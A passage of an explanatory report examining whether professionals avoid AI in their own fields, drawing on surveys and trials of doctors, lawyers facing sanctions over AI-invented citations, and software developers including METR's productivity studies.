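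Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national health records. Doctors who didn't adopt the tool tended to work in clinics that held more consultations by phone and fewer by email or video. They resembled the other doctors in age and sex, and their clinics had similar rates of antibiotic prescribing and of avoidable hospital admissions for urinary infections. There is no sign in the records that better or worse doctors were more likely to reject AI. But with only 179 doctors in the AI group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The records also describe whole clinics, which had more than three doctors on average, so they are a rough guide to any one doctor's skill.

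The doctors could not have seen the tool make mistakes, because it did not exist and they never learned which patients were infected. This rules out both algorithm aversion and the popular claim's explanation, at least for this tool. The non-adopters might have been thinking of mistakes made by other AI, such as chatbots. If so, we might expect doctors who used generative AI to treat the tool differently from those who didn't, but Huang and colleagues found no clear relationship.

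The doctors' own explanations suggest that unfamiliarity was a reason for ignoring the tool's result. Huang and colleagues asked them what they had considered when deciding whether to use it, before showing them any list of possible reasons. Doctors who expressed general scepticism ("I don't trust AI yet") or complained that they could not see how the tool worked were more likely to ignore the result. Those who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it drew on more data than they had, were more likely to use it.

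The experiment's main weakness is that the AI tool was new to these doctors, while the dipstick is a test they know well. They might have been just as cautious about a new laboratory test with the same accuracy, but the experiment had no third group to check this. So the 41% may include some reluctance towards anything new.

The doctors could also have had a good reason to give the AI result less weight. The tool used the patient's history, and a doctor who had already considered part of that history should not count it twice. However, the second half of the experiment suggests that the doctors did not reason this way. In three more cases, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, which made that result largely redundant, while others learned that the two results were independent. Both groups changed their estimates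 by almost the same amount.

Doctors may also reject AI information less often as they get to know a tool. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that this happens with radiologists who receive feedback over time, though they still reject some of it.

### Validation, privacy and liability

When the AMA asked US doctors what would make it easier to adopt AI, 88% said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, and 86% wanted their own practice or hospital and its records supplier to guarantee data privacy. Fewer cared whether leaders in their practice or specialty recommended the tool (48%) or whether other doctors they knew used it (44%).

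Doctors' demand for validation shows that they care about errors, but it is different from avoiding AI after catching it in a mistake. They want someone else to test the tool before they use it, perhaps because one doctor sees too few patients to notice that a tool is wrong in, say, one case in 200. It is also hard to tell from the ratings which factor holds doctors back, because a majority rated 19 of the 21 as important.

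Doctors worry less about privacy when their own institution provides the AI tool. The AMA found that 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools that the institution provides or sponsors. A hospital could therefore increase use by licensing a chatbot its doctors already know, even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

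The AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear rules on who is liable when something goes wrong had the best average rank, and 31% of doctors ranked them first. Monitoring of tools after their release came second.

None of the Danish doctors mentioned liability. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reflects Danish law, under which injured patients receive compensation without anyone blaming an individual doctor. The surveys also differed in method, since the Danish doctors wrote down whatever came to mind about an imaginary tool they were to assume was clinically approved, while the AMA included liability in a list. Still, if fear of being sued explains part of American doctors' caution, that part has more to do with the courts than with how often they see AI make mistakes.

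Some doctors also worry that using AI will cause doctors to lose skills, a concern that would remain even if AI made no mistakes. In the AMA survey, 28% were concerned about losing their own skills, and 70% were concerned about medical students and trainees.

Doctors are more restrictive about patients' use of AI. Nearly half would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret pathology (49%) or radiology (46%) results. But 68% were happy for patients to ask it about medications and side effects at least sometimes, and 64% said the same of general health questions. The AMA did not ask for their reasons. Doctors may worry most about AI when the person reading the answer cannot check it. If so, their own expertise would be a reason for them to use AI in medicine.

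## How do lawyers use AI, and how have invented citations changed that?

Most US lawyers now use AI, most often for legal research, which is at the core of their field. In Texas, 62% of attorneys used AI in 2026, up from 30% in 2024, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Legal research was the most common use (53%). ChatGPT was the most popular tool (63% of users), and Westlaw/CoCounsel was the most popular tool made for lawyers (30%).

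Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) lists legal research, correspondence, creating documents and summarising documents as lawyers' top four uses of AI. If lawyers distrusted AI only in law, they would use it for correspondence but not for legal research.

Estimates of how many lawyers use AI vary, partly because the surveys covered different groups. Law360 found that 70% of attorneys at law firms used it at least once a week, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (June 2026) is based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. The highest figure, 94%, comes from LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a survey of 543 legal professionals in the UK. LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in showing that their use is widespread.

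Lawyers in large firms use AI more than those in small firms. In the American Bar Association's (ABA) 2024 technology survey, 46% of lawyers in firms of 100 or more used it, compared with 30% in firms of 10 to 49 and 18% of solo practitioners, the ABA Journal reported. LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025) puts overall use at 30% of 512 attorneys, up from 11% in 2023. The gap by firm size remains in newer data. Blake (2026) reports in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* that by November 2026, 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully introduced generative AI across several practice areas, compared with 56% of those with 150 or more.

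Many lawyers started using chatbots before their firms did. In a survey of about 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am in autumn 2025, 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, but 46% of firms had introduced them, according to the ABA Journal. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that most firms had no formal AI policy or training. Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, put the figure for firms at 55%, in a sample where firms of up to ten lawyers made up 45% of respondents, according to the NY Daily Record (2026).

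Some lawyers may use AI less because their firms are slow to adopt it, rather than because they are reluctant. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*, a manager at the law firm BCLP says its lawyers are eager, but adoption is slow because the firm needs time to vet tools and train people.

### Accuracy and confidentiality

Among Texas attorneys who choose not to use AI, 59% cite ethical concerns, the most common reason. Those concerns could be about errors or privacy, because lawyers have duties to be truthful to the court and to keep their clients' secrets.

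Data security was the top concern in the 8am survey, according to the D.C. Bar. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) explains that case details a lawyer sends to a commercial AI service may lose attorney-client privilege, and the lawyer may then have to disclose them. A lawyer could therefore refuse to use a chatbot even if they thought its answers were excellent.

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, come closest to fitting the popular claim that experts avoid AI because they see its errors in their own field. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes an informal test in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The tool had relevant briefs to draw on, but 66% of its answers had problems, such as missing the nuances of the legal context. The paper also cites a study in which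 85% of the public defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

But some defenders do not give up on AI after seeing its errors. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one describes asking legal AI products whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. Such tools tend to give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that does not support it. Another defender asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington's state code and got the wrong one, but kept correcting the chatbot and found the answer "relatively quickly".

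Lawyers also want answers that are easier to check. In LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 35% of respondents said easier verification would most increase their use of AI, while 23% chose better handling of context and 21% chose better accuracy.

Law firm attorneys who frequently use AI have become less enthusiastic about it, even as their number has grown. According to Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 73% of those who used AI three or more times a week had a positive view of it in 2025. In 2026, the largest change was towards neutrality, with 44% seeing both pros and cons. Experience of errors could explain this, but so could the arrival of less enthusiastic users, since the group grew by about three-quarters that year.

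### Invented citations since 2023

US courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer's written argument, or brief, has to cite them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that when the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers filed sworn statements vouching for them. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

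Lawyers in the first cases often said they hadn't known that AI could invent things, or had mistaken the chatbot for a legal database like Westlaw. If that was true, they had not yet seen the errors that supposedly put experts off. These excuses became less believable as the cases multiplied and the penalties grew. The examples below come from the legal data company Vaquill (2026), Charlotin's database of such cases, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

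| Case | What the court objected to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | The lawyer noticed the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 | A "correction" deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204 |
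| *Fletcher v. Experian*, federal appeals court, February 2026 | The lawyer was not forthcoming about the errors | $2,500 |
| *United States v. Farris*, federal appeals court, April 2026 | False quotations and an invented source, after use of CoCounsel | Removal from the case without pay |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeals court, June 2026 | The lawyers corrected their filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
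| Ohio Supreme Court, November 2026 | Dishonesty about four invented cases, and other violations | Indefinite suspension |

Courts often punished lawyers more for what they did after someone found the error than for the error itself. In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that more candour would probably or possibly have brought a lighter penalty. The Ohio suspension was also for neglecting clients, so it doesn't show how severely a lawyer would be punished for four fake cases alone.

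Similar cases have occurred in England and Wales, where at least 25 in 2026 involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying the Guardian's report, describes a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies who relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Lawyers who avoid chatbots can therefore still end up relying on AI.

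### How many cases, and whose?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on content invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Not all of the cases led to a penalty.

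Vaquill downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the worldwide total for licensed lawyers is more than 800.

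We cannot tell from these figures whether lawyers are more careful than other people, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. The figures also exclude fake citations that no one noticed.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. When Robert interviewed him in November, Charlotin had counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. The last figure will rise as he finds more decisions. Judges take months to rule, so a fall in decisions reflects filings from earlier in the year or before.

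Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and says hallucinations are not a major problem overall. If he is right, the number of cases is falling mainly because AI invents fewer citations, not because lawyers have become much better at checking them.

### How a false citation reaches a court

A false citation has to pass through several hands before a judge reads it, and a simple check at any stage would stop it.

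1. **The AI tool writes it.** A chatbot that answers from its training alone predicts what a citation should look like, with party names, a volume and page number, a court and a year. The result can have the right form without belonging to any real case. Tools made for lawyers first retrieve real documents, which makes invented cases less likely, but they can still misquote a real one.
2. **A lawyer copies it into a draft.** Searching for the citation in a legal database would reveal that the case does not exist. Hicks's employer, the non-profit Free Law Project, offers a free tool for this, and a version for developers can check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million.
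3. **The lawyer builds an argument on it.** If the case is real, the search will succeed even if the AI has misstated it. Only reading the decision will show whether it supports the argument. The lawyer also needs a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overturned a decision.
4. **A colleague signs or files the brief.** This person often assumes that the author has checked it. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.
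5. **The other side looks it up.** By this stage the brief is already before the court. Charlotin's database records that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion with invented and misquoted citations in April 2026 and learned of the problem from opposing counsel. The opponents' time can be expensive, too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York lawyer who had to pay that sum to the lawyers who uncovered the errors.

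A lawyer can correct a filing and still misstate the law. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and responded by removing the quotation marks. The cases were real, but he still described them inaccurately.

### Why these cases count against the claim

Hundreds of lawyers have filed a chatbot's legal research unread, though they should be among the least likely people to do so if experts avoid AI in their own field because they see its mistakes there. Some had been well warned. The lawyer in Brinsa's example chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Charlotin's entry for a Mississippi case records five other cases in which the same firm or attorney admitted misusing AI, despite professional training.

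Legal expertise gives little protection against an invented case, because no lawyer can remember every real one. The invented name seems plausible, and the point of law may be correct. Anyone with access to a database can find out that the case is fake, even without legal training, but lawyers should know better than others that they need to check.

Expertise matters more when the AI tool misstates a real case. The defender who asked about temporary insanity had to read a judgment and understand what it decided, which a layperson would find hard. But this skill only helps a lawyer who opens the judgment. The lawyers in these cases failed because they relied on AI without checking it, whether it had invented a case or misstated a real one.

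The cases rule out the strong version of the claim, that professional knowledge is enough to make people either notice AI's errors or avoid using it. They don't show that lawyers usually miss these errors. The United States has more than a million lawyers, and when one finds a fake case in a draft and deletes it, no court hears about it. The database also doesn't record whether a lawyer was working in a familiar area. Contract disputes were the most common type in Vaquill's count, with 135 cases, but some of those lawyers may have spent most of their careers on other work, such as divorces.

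Invented citations have not driven lawyers as a group away from AI. Use among Texas attorneys doubled between 2024 and 2026, after *Mata* had made the problem famous. Use might have risen faster without the scandal, which may have scared off some of the 59% of non-users who cite ethical concerns. The kind of tool lawyers want has changed more clearly. In the LexisNexis surveys, the share who felt more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources rose from 65% at the start of 2024 to 81% in mid-2026. LexisNexis sells such tools, but the preference makes sense for anyone worried about fake cases.

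### How good are the tools made for lawyers?

Tools that search legal databases before answering still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The products have since changed, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. But the lawyer in *Farris* used such a product in 2026. Vaquill also found roughly 30 to 40 US cases in Charlotin's database that name a tool sold to lawyers, against about 57 that mention ChatGPT or a GPT model. Most cases don't identify the tool.

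How AI compares with lawyers depends on the task. In the 2025 contract study that LawNext described, AI tools and in-house commercial lawyers did the same drafting tasks, and the best tools matched or beat the lawyers. Vals AI, which tests AI models, found that legal AI tools did best at answering questions about a document, with an average score of 80.2%. On multi-step research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, lawyers scored 70.1% and Oliver, the only AI tool that took part, scored 55.2%.

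Newer tests evaluate whole briefs. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Searching for fake cases doesn't catch these errors. Catching some of them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case, so expertise may become more important for checking AI as invented citations become rarer.

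The main randomised trials of AI in legal work recruited law students, not practising lawyers. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested students using either Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources, or o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering. Both tools improved quality and raised productivity in five of six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%, and Vincent AI did not add hallucinations. Both date from 2024, so current tools may do better.

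AI may help less when the user's own work is already good. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial in which about 100 students combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. Those who used AI for the first task did it 50% to 70% better, and they still did better on the second, when nobody had AI. Everyone used AI for the revision, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse. If this also holds for practising lawyers, the best of them have a reason not to use AI on their finished work, even if it never invents a case.

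The most recent trial gave students a tool designed to make checking easy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt collection cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. A court can rule for the creditor by default in such cases, but only if the court papers meet certain requirements, such as showing that the debt is not too old. The AI assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passage in the original file. With its help, 66 law students were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than reviewers without it.

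Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 cases in which the court had already granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented the judgment, and in 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements. Trained lawyers therefore miss errors in their own field when they have too little time to look for them, with or without AI.

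There is less evidence on practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues cite a study of four software lawyers that found large time savings but did not measure changes in accuracy. The law firm Ashurst ran its own experiment with its lawyers over several months and said generative AI halved their drafting time (Bloomberg Law, *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*). Neither shows how often an experienced lawyer would catch an AI tool's mistake.

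### The duty to check

The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever tool produced it. In 2024 the ABA applied this principle to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, its main guidance on the subject. According to the opinion, as quoted by Vaquill, the amount of checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", so a list of ideas for a meeting would need less checking than a brief. Vaquill also reports that the opinion requires lawyers who manage others to set clear policies on AI.

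The opinion is more specific about confidentiality. Before entering a client's information into an AI tool, lawyers must assess whether anyone outside the firm could access that information, according to the D.C. Bar. They should also read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy. The risk is greatest with tools that learn from what users type, because they might reveal one client's information in a later answer to someone else, possibly the opposing lawyer.

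Courts have since added rules, but they differ on whether AI needs special ones. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI, but declined. The court in *Lnu* required certification for two years, but only from the firm it had sanctioned. UNC Law Library reports that one state changed its rules in 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", which covers misstated cases as well as invented ones.

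Having to read the cases AI cites can make it less attractive even to lawyers who think it is usually right, although they would also have to read cases they found themselves. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two fictitious cases. Its author said she had not used generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine where the citations came from. It still referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

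## Do software developers and other engineers use tools they distrust?

Many software developers use AI tools they distrust. In a large survey by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer website for programmers, 79% of developers used AI tools in their work, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, while 46% distrusted it.

At least 24% of respondents used AI while distrusting it, which is more than half of everyone who distrusted it. This minimum assumes that all the non-users, who made up 21.5% of respondents, distrusted AI. The real share is probably higher, because some non-users will have had other reasons for not using it.

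Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) found a similar pattern. Over 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 59% said it had improved their code. Only 24% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it a little or not at all.

### Rising use and falling trust

The share of developers using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Trust in AI's accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 2025), while distrust rose from 31% to 46% (Shein, *Stack Overflow*, TechRepublic, 2025). In 2025, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to (Stack Overflow, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025), though Shein reports this figure as the share who already use them.

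As may have happened among lawyers, average trust could have fallen because less enthusiastic developers started using AI, some only because their employer or colleagues used it. Heavier use would also have exposed developers to more of its mistakes.

Some of the change could also come from differences in who answered the survey. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Many developers now ask a chatbot simple questions instead of visiting the site. The survey may therefore miss some of the heaviest AI users.

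The next survey ran from 23 June to 5 August 2026 and received 30,903 responses, according to the Russian news article *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* ("Programmers are hooked on AI but still afraid to trust it"; Antipov, 2026). Among respondents, 83% used at least one AI tool and 66% used coding assistants or agents. A coding agent can edit files, run the program and try to fix whatever fails, with little supervision.

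Many developers use these tools for much of the day. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of respondents who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. Among respondents who used any AI tool daily, 55% spent at least two hours of the working day using AI, and 31% spent four hours or more.

The 2026 survey also asked developers how much they trusted AI output in their work. Stack Overflow (2026) received 14,304 answers.

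| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow concludes that trust in AI jumped from 31% to more than 87% in a year by comparing answers to different questions. In 2025, it asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026, it asked when they trusted it, and counted everyone who did so under at least some conditions. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong but tests everything it writes could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

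The question about use also changed. Our World in Data notes that earlier surveys asked about AI in the "development process", while the 2026 survey asked about AI in the respondent's "role at work". This could explain some of the rise from 79% to 83%. Still, use stayed very high in 2026, and only about one developer in 15 trusted AI for important decisions.

### Experienced developers

Experienced developers use AI somewhat less than their junior colleagues and trust it slightly less. The table combines the answers that Stack Overflow published in 2025 for three groups of professionals.

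| | 1–5 years of work | 5–10 years | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 85.1% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Use them daily | 55.5% | 52.8% | 47.3% |
| Trust their accuracy | 34.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% |
| Distrust their accuracy | 43.2% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Don't use them for complex tasks, or don't know how well they do | 11.7% | 13.4% | 18.0% |

The most experienced developers used AI less and distrusted it more than developers in their first five years, which gives the popular claim some support, but the differences are small. The share who used AI was 7.6 percentage points lower, though still more than three-quarters, and the share who distrusted it was 4.2 points higher. Even if all the additional distrustful developers had given up AI, distrust would explain only a little more than half of the gap in use.

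People still learning to code were more likely than any group of professionals to trust AI's accuracy (37.4%) but less likely to use it (73.3%), the opposite of what the claim predicts. Some may have avoided it because they wanted to practise or because their teachers discouraged it.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that experienced developers still turned to technical documentation first when learning something, while early-career and mid-career developers might begin with AI. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone. Lack of trust in the results was the top barrier to learning with AI, and weekly users cited it more often (47%) than daily users (38%). Distrust may lead people to use AI less, but using it more may also build their trust.

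These surveys measure what developers think of AI, not how carefully they check its code. A senior developer who distrusts AI may still accept a routine function after a quick look, because a mistake in it would be obvious. A junior developer may read the same function line by line and miss a problem that only appears when thousands of people use the program at once. Seniority can also make AI easier to use. In the Microsoft study, senior engineers were slightly more likely than others to try coding agents.

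### Why code is easier to check

Running AI-written code is only part of checking it. The check usually has several stages, and each catches a different kind of error.

1. **Compiling or loading the code.** The computer rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. This takes seconds and needs no judgement from the developer.
2. **Running automated tests.** A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the right answer. If a program is supposed to recognise valid email addresses, one test might check that it accepts "a.b@example.com" and another that it rejects "a..b@example.com", which has two dots in a row.
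3. **Reading the changes.** A developer, often a colleague of the person who submitted the code, looks for problems that the tests don't cover, such as a security hole or a design that will be hard to change later.
4. **Releasing the code.** Real users then try things that nobody thought to test. If something breaks, the team can usually go back to the previous version.

Cheap checks can make a tool worth using even if it is often wrong. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, getting an answer from AI takes *a* minutes, and checking it takes *c* minutes. If the answer is wrong, which happens with probability *p*, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is then *a* + *c* + *ph*, so using AI saves time when

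*a* + *c* < (1 − *p*) × *h*

If a task takes 60 minutes without AI, and using AI takes five minutes of prompting and ten minutes of testing, AI saves time on average as long as it is right more than 25% of the time. If testing takes 45 minutes instead, AI must be right more than 83% of the time. A developer who expects the tool to fail on half of such tasks therefore has reason to use it in the first case but not in the second.

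The formula assumes that the check finds every mistake, which testing does not guarantee. In 2025, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes output that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes developers' time. Tests can also be wrong, and in 2026, 58% of respondents used AI to write or improve them. If the same AI writes both the code and the test, both can contain the same mistake about what the program should do, and the faulty code will pass.

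Errors are harder to spot when developers can't run anything. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) asked 27 software professionals, with a median of ten years' experience, to rate short explanations of why a program treats two similar inputs differently. The participants saw the inputs and outputs but not the code, and did not know that the AI model GPT-4.1 had written the explanations. One explanation, of a program that handles dates, contained a hallucination. Participants gave it a median score of 3 out of 5 for correctness, the neutral midpoint, and only 2 for usefulness. Many seem to have noticed a problem without being sure that the explanation was false. Because this was a single explanation in a small study, it is weak evidence of how often professionals miss such errors.

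### Familiar code and live systems

Developers use AI most for the work they know best. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 69.3% of respondents used it to generate code in familiar areas, 63.8% to debug or restructure code and 49.7% to understand an unfamiliar codebase. If experts avoided AI because they see its errors in their own field, familiar code should be near the bottom of this list. Part of the difference may be that developers write familiar code more often than they join new projects.

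Developers are less interested in using AI to communicate than to write code. About 75% of respondents rated it useful or very useful for writing code, but only 35% said the same of communication tasks, and 46% neither used it for communication nor planned to. Most developers are not professional writers, so the popular claim implies that they should be less critical of AI for communication. Ardan Labs suggests that the difference is due to clear feedback, since developers can test code but have no similar test for whether a message will annoy a colleague. They may also find that explaining the situation to a chatbot takes longer than writing the message.

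Developers are more cautious with AI on systems that customers are already using. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot them, according to Stack Overflow. Of the developers in the 2025 survey who ruled out AI for at least one kind of task, 76% ruled it out for deployment and monitoring, compared with 29% for writing code. Developers may find an error in a live system quickly, but they also have to consider the damage it could do before then, such as deleting customers' data or taking a shop offline.

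Developers also avoid AI for reasons other than its errors. Antipov reports that almost 59% of respondents in 2026 named a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies. The most common reason, at 17.1%, was fear of losing their skills or of training their own replacement.

### METR's 2025 trial

Developers may be good at judging whether code works but bad at judging whether AI saves them time. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers, run between February and June 2025.

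All 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they knew very well. Anyone can read and help improve the code of such projects, and these averaged 1.1 million lines. The developers typically had more than ten years of professional experience and had spent an average of five years on their project. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks on the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to a group where generative AI was allowed or one where it was prohibited. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers defined the tasks before learning which ones would allow AI, so they could not pick easier ones for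 AI.

The researchers compared the average time per task in the two groups:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative *S* means that AI saved time. The calculation included time spent revising code after another developer reviewed it, and it adjusted for the expected difficulty of each task.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
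| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take about 119 minutes with it, while the developer would remember it as taking about 80. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% slower, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' estimate.

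Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using sources that included 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, while the other ten remained unclear. Some of the contributing factors were specific to the setting, so the result may not apply to a beginner or to a small new project. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although METR gave them basic training.

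The trial bears on the popular claim because these developers were experts in a very narrow sense and still overestimated AI in their own field. They misjudged the total time they spent prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. They didn't necessarily overlook AI's mistakes, since the projects had high standards and accepted code rarely contained errors. A developer can know that an answer is wrong and still underestimate *a* and *c* in the formula above.

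### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the new developers (15% faster to 9% slower), though both intervals include no effect.

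METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, as the study required for about half their tasks. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

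The trial therefore lacked many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so the true time saving was probably larger than the estimates. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the problem worse. Agents made time harder to measure too, because developers could work on something else while an agent was running.

METR thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The earlier 19% slowdown was measured with older tools, and the second trial did not produce a reliable figure to replace it.

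A growing share of these experienced developers, many of whom were working on projects they knew well, would not do half their work without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts avoid AI in their own field. However, their reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it saved them time, because the developers in the first trial were wrongly convinced that it had.

METR (2026) later surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, founders and academics, between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple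 chart would show well enough.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers suspect this is because the staff knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public work available, and METR was confident that both had overstated the increase. The sample was not representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

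### Engineers who design bridges, machines and power systems

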